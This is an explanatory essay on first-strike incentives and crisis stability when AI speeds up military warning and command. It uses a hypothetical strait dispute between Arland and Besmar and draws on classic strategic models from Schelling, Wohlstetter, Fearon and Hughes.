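# First-strike advantage in an AI-accelerated crisis and the impaired decisions of the side that acts second

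## What does it mean for a crisis to reward striking first?

A state has a first-strike advantage when it would do better in a war if it struck first than if its opponent did. Strategists have worried about this advantage since the 1950s, at first because bombers and missiles stood exposed on their bases. Later they worried that an attacker might bypass the weapons and strike the radars, radio links and headquarters needed to order their use. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence to those warning and command systems.

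Two neighbours, Arland and Besmar, dispute a strait. Neither government wants a war over it. Each has modern forces that depend on a few dozen radars, a handful of satellites, some undersea cables and three or four headquarters. After two patrol ships collide, both go on alert. Arland's generals tell their president that missiles and a cyberattack in the first hour would leave Besmar's fleet without orders, and unable to locate Arland's ships, for perhaps two days. They add, correctly, that Besmar could do the same to Arland and that Besmar's generals are probably telling their prime minister so.

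Suppose Arland's government scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100. Peace is worth 100, a war in which Arland strikes first is worth 60, and a war in which Besmar strikes first is worth 20. Besmar likewise gives 100 to peace, 60 to a war in which it strikes first, and 20 to a war in which Arland does. A side's *first-strike premium* is the difference between the score it expects from a war if it strikes first and the score it expects if its opponent does. Here the premium is 40 points for each side. The *second mover* is the side that is attacked first and must respond with what survives.

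Both sides still do better in peace than in either war, but Arland cannot secure peace alone. If it waits, it gets 100 if Besmar also waits and 20 if Besmar attacks. The surer Arland becomes that an attack is coming, the better the 60 from striking first looks. Besmar can work this out and grow more nervous in turn. Thomas Schelling, the Cold War strategist, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. *Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. Arland and Besmar have it only as long as each stays confident that the other will wait.

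Now suppose both sides have nuclear missiles that the other can neither destroy nor cut off from their commanders. Each then has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with great force after absorbing an attack. Both capitals would be ruined whoever started the war, so Arland might score it at 2 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second. That one-point premium is too small to tempt either side. In a purely conventional crisis, retaliation is not assured, and the second mover may lose its fleet and the strait and be unable to make the attacker regret it. But it would survive the loss, so waiting is less frightening than it would be for a nuclear state that feared losing its power to retaliate.

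Nuclear specialists often use these terms more narrowly, or much more loosely. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), noted that people who talk of redefining "strategic stability" have never agreed on what it means. He cites Edward Warner, a Pentagon representative at the New START arms talks, who found three uses. In the narrowest, it means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. In a broader use, it means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and in the broadest, that the security environment is generally peaceful. Crisis stability falls under the narrowest use, although the same problem can arise without nuclear weapons, as in the strait.

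Arland launches a *preemptive strike* if it attacks tonight because it believes Besmar will attack at dawn. It launches a *preventive strike* if it thinks no attack is imminent but attacks because Besmar will have twice as many satellites in three years. Proof that Besmar's missiles are still in their sheds would remove the reason for a preemptive strike, but not for a preventive one.

### What there is to blind

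In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became US defence secretary, divided the American nuclear command system into sensors, communications links, command posts, and the procedures for using them.

The sensors that collect evidence for nuclear warning include early-warning radars, satellites, and instruments that detect sound in the sea or tremors in the ground. Carter put the flight time of a submarine-launched missile at about 10 minutes and that of a land-based intercontinental missile at about 30. That is enough time for bombers and flying command posts to take off, but not to prepare a society for an attack. He thought the sensors might be most useful afterwards, since their record of the attack may be the only good account a president has of its nature and scale. The president needs that record to choose a response that fits the attack.

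Communication links carry warnings in and orders out, and each kind of link has its own weakness. An attack can cut telephone lines. Nuclear explosions at high altitude can disrupt satellite signals. Seawater stops nearly all radio waves, so in 1985 the US Navy planned to reach its submerged missile submarines in wartime through an aircraft trailing an antenna several miles long.

A *command node* is a post, computer system or person that gathers information or passes on orders. Carter stressed that leaders in a bunker would be helpless without warning displays, communications terminals, codes and a trained staff. The United States relied heavily on converted Boeing 747s as flying command posts, which the Soviet Union could not target in flight but could destroy on the airstrip if the crew took off too late. To guard against that, the Air Force had kept at least one other flying command post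 in the air at all times since 1961.

The procedures must meet two conflicting demands. Forces must never fire without an order (negative control), and they must reliably obey a genuine one (positive control). Strict negative control is safest in peacetime, but it leaves the weapons idle if an enemy kills the people who give the orders. Specialists use the term *NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) for the sensors, links and procedures by which leaders receive warning and order nuclear use.

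Conventional forces have the same kinds of parts. A radar follows a ship, a data link passes its position to a missile battery, and officers in an operations centre decide whether to shoot. Without these a country loses battles, but without NC3 it might be unable to retaliate at all. The two systems used to be fairly separate. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, traces how the United States merged them from the Gulf War of 1991 onwards, as commanders found that strategic satellites were very good at guiding precision weapons. By 2018 every NC3 asset mentioned in the Pentagon's nuclear review also served conventional forces, except the equipment that controls the delivery systems for nuclear weapons. This sharing is called *entanglement*. Because of it, an attacker who only wants to blind an army may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

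### Where AI sits

AI can be used at each of these points. *AI decision support* is software that uses AI to fuse data, identify targets or propose actions to a human commander. Data fusion combines radar returns, satellite images and intercepted signals into one picture. Target identification distinguishes missile launchers from lorries, and planning tools suggest which unit should strike which target, and in what order. AI can also help people find weaknesses in an opponent's networks or defend their own, and it can steer uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines that carry sensors or weapons.

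It is harder to say how much of this is in service. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* describes growing AI use across many systems with military applications, but classes military AI as still evolving and less mature than cyberweapons. The US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026, but those acknowledgements concern cyber operations in general and are not evidence about AI.

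The roundtable's larger worry is that sensors everywhere, AI to process what they collect, and accurate conventional missiles could together expose mobile launchers, and perhaps submarines, that have so far survived by hiding. Its editors also list ways in which AI could calm a crisis, for instance by helping analysts find the signal in a mass of data. A force that fights better because of such software also has more to lose when the software fails, which writers on the subject call the capability/vulnerability paradox.

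### From vulnerable weapons to vulnerable command

The underlying reasoning predates AI. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the view, held by most Western commentators at the time, that two nuclear powers would deter each other more or less automatically. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote, and the number of weapons each side has before the war is a poor measure of that ability.

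Wohlstetter disputed a journalist's claim that ten American bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He replied that even if the ten bombers were spread over ten bases, in shelters that held up right to the lip of the bomb crater, the odds of any one of them surviving the attack directed at it were about one in a million. The defender could not solve this by simply buying more bombers, because a squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and a missile costing about $16 million might eliminate it. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour.

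Vulnerable weapons also invite attack because the other side may think they are meant for a first strike. The United States was about to station medium-range missiles in Europe, close to Soviet forces and without strong shelters. These missiles might not survive to retaliate but would be very good at striking first, so a Soviet planner could reasonably suspect that this was their purpose. Wohlstetter wrote that if both sides had such forces, waiting would be the most dangerous choice for either, as in a gun duel in a Western.

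Part of Wohlstetter's paper was a forecast, and Americans in those years did overrate Soviet missile strength, but the paper's logic does not depend on the forecast. It assumes that leaders might see war as the lesser risk, and Wohlstetter named some situations in which they could: a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, revolt spreading among the Soviet satellites, or fear of an American attack. Only the last is a motive for preemption in the strict sense.

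He also listed six hurdles that any retaliatory force must clear. It has to

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime,
2. survive the attack,
3. receive a decision to retaliate,
4. reach enemy territory,
5. get past the air defences, and
6. destroy its target despite shelters.

Wohlstetter gave the third hurdle only a few lines. An enemy could jam long-distance radio and destroy communication centres. He noted that mobile forces, including submarines and airborne bombers, had the most trouble with this hurdle, although their mobility helped them over the second.

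Twenty years later that remark had become a separate argument. In *National Security and the Concept of Strategic Stability*, Steinbruner (1978) objected that analysts measured stability mainly by how many missiles would survive. This measure left out the opposing command systems, which were perhaps the "most sensitive dimension" of stability at the force levels of the day. Steinbruner also argued that the requirements for stable command conflicted with the advice analysts drew from the usual measure. The mobile forces are a possible example, because a state that scatters its missiles to protect them also has more communication links to maintain. Steinbruner returned to the subject in "Nuclear Decapitation" (*Foreign Policy*, winter 1981–82).

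Steinbruner (1986) later put his argument most starkly in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*. He accepted that a fairly large number of individual weapons would probably survive a dedicated attack, but argued that the organisations managing them would not. He put the share of either superpower's arsenal needed to disable the other's command system at between 1 and 5 per cent, and thought 1 per cent was likely enough. He concluded that although both superpowers had every reason to avoid war, each also had a powerful incentive to start one if it judged that it could no longer avert a threat to its command. The percentages deserve some caution, because he gives a range of other people's estimates and no calculation, but his argument requires only that the share be small.

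Others reached similar conclusions. Bruce Blair, in Brookings' *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), argued that leaders and analysts had focused on weapons and neglected the system that would warn of an attack and coordinate the response. Paul Bracken, quoted in The New York Review of Books, thought the greatest change in nuclear forces over twenty years was the "shift from loose to tight coupling" of warning and response. Carter was more measured. He reported the fear that the United States was a paper tiger, whose command an enemy could decapitate, as one of several alarming possibilities, and complained that constructive advice was rarer than alarm. He also noted that American military leaders had suggested attacking the Soviet leadership, though if they succeeded there might be no one left to help end the war. Carter concluded that money could improve the system but could not make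 nuclear war predictable.

Hersman and colleagues, by contrast, describe Cold War command and control as full of back-ups and say that people considered it invulnerable. That is hard to reconcile with Steinbruner's 1 per cent figure. The accounts may differ partly because Hersman and colleagues describe what officials believed, while Steinbruner describes what a determined attacker could have done, which was never tested.

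Steinbruner's attacker had to fire nuclear weapons and expect some in return. The *Introduction* raises the possibility that cyber and conventional attacks could now achieve part of the same effect, and that an attacker might count on the victim hesitating to answer them with nuclear weapons. If attackers come to believe that, they could start to see a first strike as risky rather than suicidal.

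### The argument in four steps

Put in order, the argument from command vulnerability to war goes like this:

1. Sensors, links and command nodes are easier to disable than the weapons they serve.
2. A second mover that loses them decides and fights badly, even if most of its weapons survive.
3. Each side knows this and fears going second.
4. Both therefore come under pressure to act early in a crisis, including two states that would prefer peace.

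Any of the four steps could fail independently. Back-up systems might keep the second mover informed, in which case the first step fails. Orders agreed in advance might let its forces keep fighting without central command. Leaders may also misjudge their own weakness, and so feel no pressure to strike when their network is vulnerable, or great pressure when it is safe. The last step is the least certain, because a frightened state can act early without attacking, for example by sending its ships to sea, moving its leaders out of the capital, or contacting its opponent. The opponent will see some of these moves as preparations for a first strike.

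## When would a state that prefers peace strike anyway?

A government that prefers peace will still attack if it is sure enough that an attack is coming. How sure it has to be depends on the harm it expects from starting a war that nobody else wanted and the harm it expects from waiting while the opponent strikes first. Economists began to model this choice mathematically in the late 1950s, and their simplest models need only a few lines of arithmetic.

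### The burglar downstairs

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational sides that both want peace could reason their way into a war. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot. He may also think the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Each side's small fear seems bound to increase the other's until someone fires.

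In Schelling's model, the players' fear of each other did not keep escalating. He gave each player 1 for peace, 0 if both attack at once, 0.5 for attacking a player who holds back, and −0.5 for holding back and being attacked. Two rational players with these payoffs do not attack each other. Schelling then added a fixed chance, known to both players, that each would attack without good reason, whether from madness, by accident, or from a secret preference for war.

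If each player has a 0.2 chance of attacking for no reason, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking an opponent who means to wait is worth 0.4, so both wait. If the chance is 0.8 for each, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 0.5. Below that level, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the original risk, and above it both sides attack for certain. One dangerous player is enough to make both attack. If the burglar has a 0.8 chance of shooting for no reason and the householder 0.2, the householder shoots in self-defence, and the burglar, who can work this out, shoots too.

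The spiral returns if people act out of fear. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot, the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened, and each one's fear keeps raising the other's. Governments can behave like this even if no individual in them does. Schelling pointed out that each cabinet member may have a different threshold for attacking, so a rising threat leads more of them to favor an attack, and the decision may depend on which members are present.

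More worryingly, a state that prefers peace may also strike when both sides calculate carefully but rely on imperfect warning. A radar crew can miss a real bomber, or mistake a seagull for one and start a war. For a given budget, reducing one of these errors generally increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will tell its crew to react on less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has a sound reason to react on less evidence too.

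Schelling noticed that if the two sides were equally likely to attack on purpose and had to have identical warning systems, both would be better off with none. A milder agreement to react more slowly would be hard to police, because inspectors can count radars but cannot see a crew's instructions on how long to wait.

### How sure is sure enough?

A simpler model than Schelling's gives a rule of thumb. Let peace cost nothing, let striking first cost F, and let being struck first cost S. If *p* is the chance that the opponent will attack, waiting has an expected cost of *p* × S. A government that wants to keep its costs down will therefore

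> strike if *p* × S > F, that is, if *p* > F/S.

Suppose F is 40 and S is 50. The threshold is 0.8, so the government attacks only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its opponent will. Now suppose the opponent becomes able to blind the government's radars and cut off its headquarters in the first hour. S, the loss from being struck first, rises to 160, while F, the loss from striking first, stays at 40. The threshold falls to 0.25. The government likes war no more than before, but it will now attack if it is 30 per cent sure that its opponent will, when previously it would not have attacked at that level of suspicion.

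Arland's scores for the strait, measured as losses from peace, are an F of 40 and an S of 80, so its threshold is 0.5. When both countries had secure nuclear forces, F was 98 and S was 99, so Arland would have had to be about 99 per cent sure of being attacked before it struck first.

The first-strike premium is S minus F, but the threshold is F divided by S. With F at 40 and S at 50, the premium is 10 and the threshold is 0.8. If F were 5 and S were 15, the premium would still be 10, but the threshold would be 0.33. A given premium is therefore more tempting when the expected losses from war are small. This is one reason a conventional crisis can be less stable than a nuclear one, even though there is less to lose.

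The rule assumes that Arland's strike works equally well if Besmar is already attacking. Schelling instead scored a simultaneous attack well below a surprise attack. Suppose Arland loses 100, rather than 40, if it strikes while Besmar's attack is under way. With S at 160, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.4. A government is likely to be surest of an attack when the other side's missiles are about to launch, and by then it has less to gain from striking first.

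Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk". He wanted to know which weapons would make a Soviet attack less likely. He warned that if the critical risk was low, attacking could be a rational response even to the highly ambiguous signs that any warning system produces from time to time. Submarines, bombers kept in the air and sheltered missiles would raise the Soviet critical risk towards 1, because a surprise attack on them would gain so little.

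Ellsberg also showed that buying the exposed medium-range missiles Wohlstetter had objected to could make a Soviet first strike more likely in two ways. The missiles would make an American first strike more damaging, so the Soviet Union would lose more by being struck first and its critical risk would fall. They would also give Moscow more reason to expect an American attack.

Peace can also become less attractive, as Wohlstetter warned. If peace brings a loss of D, the threshold becomes (F − D)/(S − D). With F at 40 and S at 50, a loss of 30 from peace lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. If that loss exceeds 40, the government will attack even if it is certain that its opponent will not, so its strike is no longer preemptive.

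By the late 1980s, analysts at RAND were using the same two costs to assess whole arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared the cost of striking first with the potential cost of waiting and risking an enemy first strike. *First-Strike Stability* (Kent and Thaler, 1989) set out the method at greater length. An index built on these costs assesses the forces regardless of what either government currently suspects. That is useful to a planner choosing missiles for the next decade, but a president deciding what to do in a crisis also needs an estimate of *p*.

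Kent and colleagues defined stability as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as having a motive to strike first. Under that definition, the crisis would be unstable if Besmar believed Arland had such a motive, even if Arland had every reason to wait. They found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988, but warned that merely cutting the number of weapons would do little to improve stability and might reduce it. The type of weapon and the way it was based mattered more.

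Two years later, in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) judged stability robust but concluded that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally erode it. This is probably because a defence reduces F far more than S, which lowers the threshold. Suppose a defence can stop 200 warheads. It hardly matters against a surprise attack by 2,000, but it stops two-thirds of the 300 that survive to retaliate.

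### When no bargain will hold

The analysis so far assumes that peace has a fixed value, but governments can change that value by bargaining. If Besmar fears that Arland will attack, it can offer Arland more of the strait. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon worked out when such an offer can succeed.

Suppose the whole strait is worth 1. Arland wins a war with probability 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.4 if Besmar does, and each side loses 0.15 by fighting. Striking first is worth 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 to Arland, so it prefers peace if its share is above 0.45. The same is true of Besmar. Their minimum shares add up to 0.9, which is less than the whole strait, so any split that gives Arland between 0.45 and 0.55 keeps the peace.

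Now suppose that each side learns to blind the other, and the odds become 0.7 for the side that strikes first and 0.3 for the second mover. Each can get 0.55 by attacking, so each wants at least 0.55 to stay at peace. Together they want 1.1 straits. In general, a peaceful bargain exists only if

> odds when striking first − odds when struck first ≤ the two sides' combined costs of war.

In the first example the gap is 0.2, which is less than the combined costs of 0.3. In the second the gap is 0.4, and no bargain will hold.

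Both governments would still prefer an even split to a war in which both attacked at once, which would be worth only 0.35 to each. But neither can trust the other to keep the deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They have no sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, and the prospect of future dealings does not deter cheating, because a man who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate later.

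The table compares Fearon's condition with the critical risk, which are used to answer different questions. It assumes that the two countries share the strait equally and that war costs each of them 0.15.

| Odds of winning: striking first / struck first | Arland's share in a bargain that holds | Value of a war it starts | Value of a war its opponent starts | Critical risk at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
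| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | none | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 |

When a state's chance of winning is 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.4 if it strikes second, a bargain exists. But either government will abandon an even split if it thinks the chance of attack is above 20 per cent. Fearon's condition fails only when the first-strike advantage is so large that a state would attack even if it were sure the other would not. Fear of being attacked can lead a state to strike at a much smaller advantage.

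Fearon doubted that the extreme case explains many wars. If the advantage of striking first were large enough to rule out every bargain, he argued, leaders would say that one side would attack no matter how they settled their disputes. He found no leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first. They had been living at peace with the same weapons a few weeks earlier. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other causes of war worse by leaving less room for a deal, as in 1914, when a few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides.

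Secrecy is one of those other causes. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff gave his country an even chance against Russia if it attacked immediately. The Russians believed that Japan would not dare to attack, and refused to compromise. Japan could not correct them by explaining how it planned to win, because Russia could then have prepared. A state that has found a way into its opponent's command network faces much the same problem. It might get a better deal by revealing what it can do, but the opponent would then fix the vulnerability.

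Some scholars doubt that states like Arland and Besmar, which prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack, should have a problem at all. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two such states would fail to reassure each other if they could talk. He also cited Robert Powell, who argued that rational adversaries do not fall into Schelling's spiral. Schelling largely agreed about calculating players with reliable information. His model produced no spiral between them, and he noted that talking could settle the matter. He found a spiral only where there were nerves, divided governments or faulty warning, and talking does little to correct a radar that mistakes seagulls for bombers.

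A more powerful opening blow does not always make war more likely. Fearon distinguishes weapons that improve the attacker's odds from weapons that make the result more extreme, so that one side wins everything and the other loses everything. If both governments care most about survival, the second kind can make war look worse to both and leave more room for a bargain.

### Where the premium comes from

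Fearon took the odds of winning as given. A model of naval combat shows how striking first can change them. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, treated a battle between missile ships as an exchange of salvos, each of which arrives as a single pulse. He wanted to know whether tougher ships were worth the money. Wills (2022) reports that his equations have since become a standard method of understanding cruise-missile combat. The basic one is:

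> ships disabled = (accurate missiles fired at the fleet − missiles the fleet stops) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

In this example, Arland and Besmar have ten ships each. Every ship fires 1.5 accurate missiles and can stop one, and a single hit disables a ship. A full salvo is 15 missiles and a full defence stops 10, so five get through. The table shows one salvo from Arland and whatever Besmar can fire back.

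| | Arland's missiles that hit | Besmar's ships left | Besmar's reply | Arland's ships left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire at once | 5 | 5 | 15 fired, 5 hit | 5 |
| Arland fires first | 5 | 5 | 7.5 fired, none hit | 10 |
| Arland fires first after jamming has halved Besmar's defence | 10 | 0 | none | 10 |

The fleets are identical, so only the order of fire and the jamming can explain the difference. If Arland fires first, it disables five of Besmar's ships before they can fire. Besmar's other five cannot launch enough missiles to get past the defences of Arland's ten undamaged ships, and Arland's second salvo disables them. With the jamming, Arland's first salvo disables all ten of Besmar's ships.

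These losses affect the critical risk. Suppose each country loses the equivalent of ten ships in trade and lives, whoever starts the war. Counting only the first salvo and the reply, F is 10 and S is 15, so the critical risk is 0.67. If each side can also jam the other, S rises to 20 and the critical risk falls to 0.5.

Hughes saw a similar pattern in the carrier battles of 1942. He estimated that one carrier's aircraft could put one enemy carrier out of action. A fleet of three carriers that strikes first against a fleet of two therefore disables both and loses none. If the smaller fleet strikes first, the larger one has only one carrier left against two. Hughes concluded that a side won handsomely only by attacking effectively before its enemy could. American fighters and anti-aircraft guns were so good by 1944 that he had to add defence to his equation to match the results.

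In the missile age, finding the enemy first matters even more. Hughes gave each fleet one multiplier for how well it finds its targets and another for how ready its defences are, both from 0 to 1. The jamming in the table sets Besmar's readiness at 0.5. An attack that reduced Besmar's ability to find targets to 0 would prevent it from striking back, even if every ship were still afloat and fully armed.

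The model is very sensitive to its inputs. If each ship fired two accurate missiles instead of 1.5, a simultaneous exchange would disable all 20 ships. If each still fired 1.5 but could also stop 1.5, neither side would lose any. Hughes found that the danger of such swings grows as a fleet's hitting power outstrips its ability to take damage. If ships were tougher and took two hits to disable, Arland's surprise salvo without jamming would disable two or three ships instead of five.

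The equation also assumes that missiles spread evenly over their targets, that defences stop everything until they are saturated, and that both fleets are in range. Hughes did not offer it as a forecast. He summarised a study by the naval officer Thomas Beall, whose simple models matched 14 battles from the two world wars fairly well, but only by using facts that nobody knew until afterwards, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. Arland's generals would have the same difficulty, because their case for striking first depends heavily on how well the jamming will work, and they cannot be sure of that before they try it.

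### The race to decide

The second mover may still avoid the worst harm if it can act before the attack takes effect. Suppose Arland's attack will cut Besmar's links in 20 minutes. Besmar needs 5 minutes to detect the attack, 30 to decide what to do and 5 to transmit the order. That is 40 minutes in all, so the order would be 20 minutes too late.

Besmar responds by cutting its decision time to 5 minutes, perhaps with software that assembles the evidence and proposes a reply. It now needs 15 minutes and has 5 to spare. Then Arland speeds up its attack, so that the links fail after 10 minutes. Besmar is late again, this time by 5 minutes, and has also given up 25 minutes it could have used to check whether the attack was real. Besmar cannot catch up by deciding even faster, because detecting the attack and sending the order already take the full 10 minutes. The figures are invented but not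 far-fetched, since Carter also estimated about 10 minutes for the flight of a submarine-launched missile.

The lost time matters because most alarms in a crisis may be false. Suppose Besmar's government puts the chance of an attack tonight at 5 per cent. Its sensors raise the alarm in 90 per cent of real attacks, but also on 10 per cent of quiet nights. Out of 1,000 nights, the alarm will sound on 45 when an attack is coming and on 95 when none is, so an attack is coming about 32 per cent of the times it sounds. If Besmar's threshold is 80 per cent, it waits. If blinding has lowered the threshold to 25 per cent, it attacks, and about two times in three the other country was not about to attack.

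If Besmar has its 25 minutes back, and checking exposes nine out of ten false alarms and never dismisses a real attack, the 95 false alarms fall to between 9 and 10. An alarm that passes the check is then a real attack about 83 per cent of the time, so even a government with a threshold of 0.8 would act on it.

If Arland knows that Besmar will attack on an unchecked alarm, it must allow for a mistaken attack as well as a deliberate one. The chance of an attack from Besmar then rises from 5 per cent to between 14 and 15 per cent. If Arland has the same sensors and the same low threshold, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack rises from 32 per cent to about 60 per cent. This is Schelling's spiral, and it happens without either government becoming more aggressive, because each is correctly allowing for the other's haste.

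Schelling's solution was to make speed less important. If each side were confident that its forces could survive an attack and hit back, he wrote, there would be less need to react quickly to what might be a false alarm. This also applies to command links, since a fleet that can operate under standing orders for a day after losing its headquarters does not need a decision in 5 minutes.

### What the models leave out

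All these models make the choice look more limited than it is, because a state can also take precautions short of an attack, such as sending ships to sea, that can make waiting safer. If these precautions halve S from 160 to 80, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5, provided that Besmar does not mistake them for preparations to attack.

Starting a war also hurts the attacker politically. Fearon notes that in 1914 political concerns weighed against the military case for going first until the end. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried that if Germany looked like the aggressor, it would lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against it. A government that expects to lose allies or trade by attacking should add that loss to F. If S is 160 and the loss raises F from 40 to 70, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.44. Political losses like these may help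 explain why preemptive wars have been rare.

Leaders can also miscalculate. The value of 40 for F may assume that the opening attack goes to plan. If it fails three times in ten, and a failed attack is as bad as being struck first, F is 76 and the threshold is 0.475. A government that assumed success would attack on a suspicion of 30 per cent, when by its own values it should have waited.

Leaders also do not always decide by calculating the likely outcomes. Some may attack out of desperation or because they have decided that war is inevitable, and others may hold back from an advantageous first strike because they think it wrong. At RAND, Davis (1989) modelled how people make this decision in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, and experimenters have since tested whether players in simple games preempt.

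The largest omission from the conventional examples is nuclear retaliation. Secure nuclear forces on both sides push the threshold close to 1, but the threshold for a conventional attack on a nuclear-armed state is harder to estimate. Suppose that F is 40 and S is 160, but that Arland's attack carries a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear reply that would inflict a further loss of 1,000. This adds 100 to F and raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.875. If a war that Besmar started would carry the same risk, S also rises by 100 and the threshold is only 0.54. If Arland's leaders convince themselves that Besmar would never dare to use nuclear weapons, their threshold returns to 0.25.

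## What can an opening attack disable, and for how long?

Arland's generals promised their president that an opening attack would disable Besmar's command network for perhaps two days. If the network is down for only two hours, Arland may fire a salvo or two before Besmar recovers. If Besmar switches to a spare headquarters within ten minutes, Arland gains very little from starting the war.

The table compares the main kinds of attack. The durations for power and data centres come from recent wars. The others are rough estimates, because armed forces rarely publish how fast they can replace a radar or open a spare headquarters.

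| Attack | What the victim loses | Reversible? | Time to restore | How sure the attacker can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming or spoofing | Radio contact or satellite navigation near the transmitter | Yes | Until the transmitter stops or the victim finds another method | Fairly sure at short range |
| Interference with a satellite | Images, warning or a relay | Usually | Minutes to hours | Unsure, since the effect is hard to see from the ground |
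| Destruction of a satellite | The satellite, and perhaps its service | No | Until others take over or a replacement reaches orbit | Sure of the hit, less sure that the service stops |
| Intrusion that shuts down a facility | Use of a headquarters or processing centre | Usually | Probably hours or days, less with good back-ups | Unsure before and during the attack |
| Intrusion that corrupts data | A picture that staff can trust | Yes, but trust may return slowly | Unpredictable | Unsure |
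| Strike on a radar or command post | The site and perhaps its staff | No | Minutes if a back-up takes over, otherwise weeks or more | Fairly sure against a fixed site |
| Cut cables | Traffic on that route | By repair | Until a crew or ship can reach the break | Sure of the cut, less sure of the effect |
| Strikes on the power supply | Mains electricity | By repair | Up to four days for a blackout in Ukraine, much longer for the plant | Sure of the damage, less sure that forces with generators stop |
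| Strikes on data centres | Computing and stored data | By repair | Months in the Gulf | Sure of the damage, less sure of any military effect |

### Jamming and satellites

A jammer drowns a signal in noise on the same frequency. A spoofer sends a false signal that the receiver takes for the real one, so a ship may plot its position miles from where it is. Range, power, antennas and knowledge of the enemy's signals all limit such attacks, according to Kunertova (2026) in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study with the office of NATO's chief scientist. Because the attacks injure nobody directly and their effects are reversible, they are attractive to a government that wants to blind its opponent for an hour without committing itself to a war.

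Interference with satellite navigation is also common in peacetime. Cases in Poland rose from 1,908 in October 2024 to 2,732 in January 2025, according to European Union figures cited by the Atlantic Council. Besmar could therefore learn little from jamming alone about whether an attack had begun.

Victims can also work around jamming. *The coming compute war in Ukraine* (Kaluderovic, 2026) describes a Ukrainian interceptor drone that locks onto its target by camera and then cuts its own radio link, leaving the jammer no signal to disrupt. The Starlink satellites that carry much of Ukraine's military traffic are hard to jam in orbit, though Russian jammers can reach the terminals on the ground. Kaluderovic expects that Ukraine's present way of fighting would collapse within days without those terminals, because Ukraine has no other network of that capacity. This forecast suggests that a reversible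 attack could do lasting harm if the attacker can sustain it.

The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) surveyed 13 countries that are developing ways to attack satellites, and found that combatants in active conflicts had used only non-destructive methods. It covers events only up to 28 February 2026, so it excludes the fighting in the Gulf that March. According to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026), the United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals, which range from jammers to destructive missiles launched directly at satellites.

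Debris is one reason an attacker might avoid destroying satellites. The Secure World Foundation reports that anti-satellite weapons tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued fragments, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. An attacker that relies on its own satellites would add to this debris by destroying others, and could not keep it away from its own.

In a conventional crisis, Besmar may lose some ships if it goes without a satellite for a few hours. Hersman and colleagues warn that between nuclear powers, jamming an entangled satellite could cause escalation, and the victim has to decide what the jamming means before it ends.

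### Intrusions

Intrusions into computer networks are harder to time and measure. According to Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the most capable states could probably interfere with the electricity, cooling or door locks of a centre that processes military intelligence. Most such centres should have a generator or a manual alternative, so the loss would be short, and an attacker would need its missiles ready to exploit it. The encrypted links in and out of the building are harder to interfere with, because many of them require physical access.

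Schneider worries most about an intrusion that leaves the centre running but changes what its staff see, which she thinks is both more likely and more dangerous than a shutdown. A small manipulation, once discovered, could make staff distrust everything the system shows them. Removing the false data might take an afternoon, but they would still have to decide whether they had found all of it.

Kunertova notes that the attacker needs prior intelligence to find the right data and processing centres, and that the effects are difficult to assess in real time. If Besmar's headquarters goes quiet, Arland may not know whether the intrusion worked or the crew has moved to another channel.

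### Headquarters, cables and power

A missile strike on a fixed radar is easier to plan and verify than one on a command post. The attacker knows where the radar is and can photograph the wreck, but a command post's staff and their work can move elsewhere.

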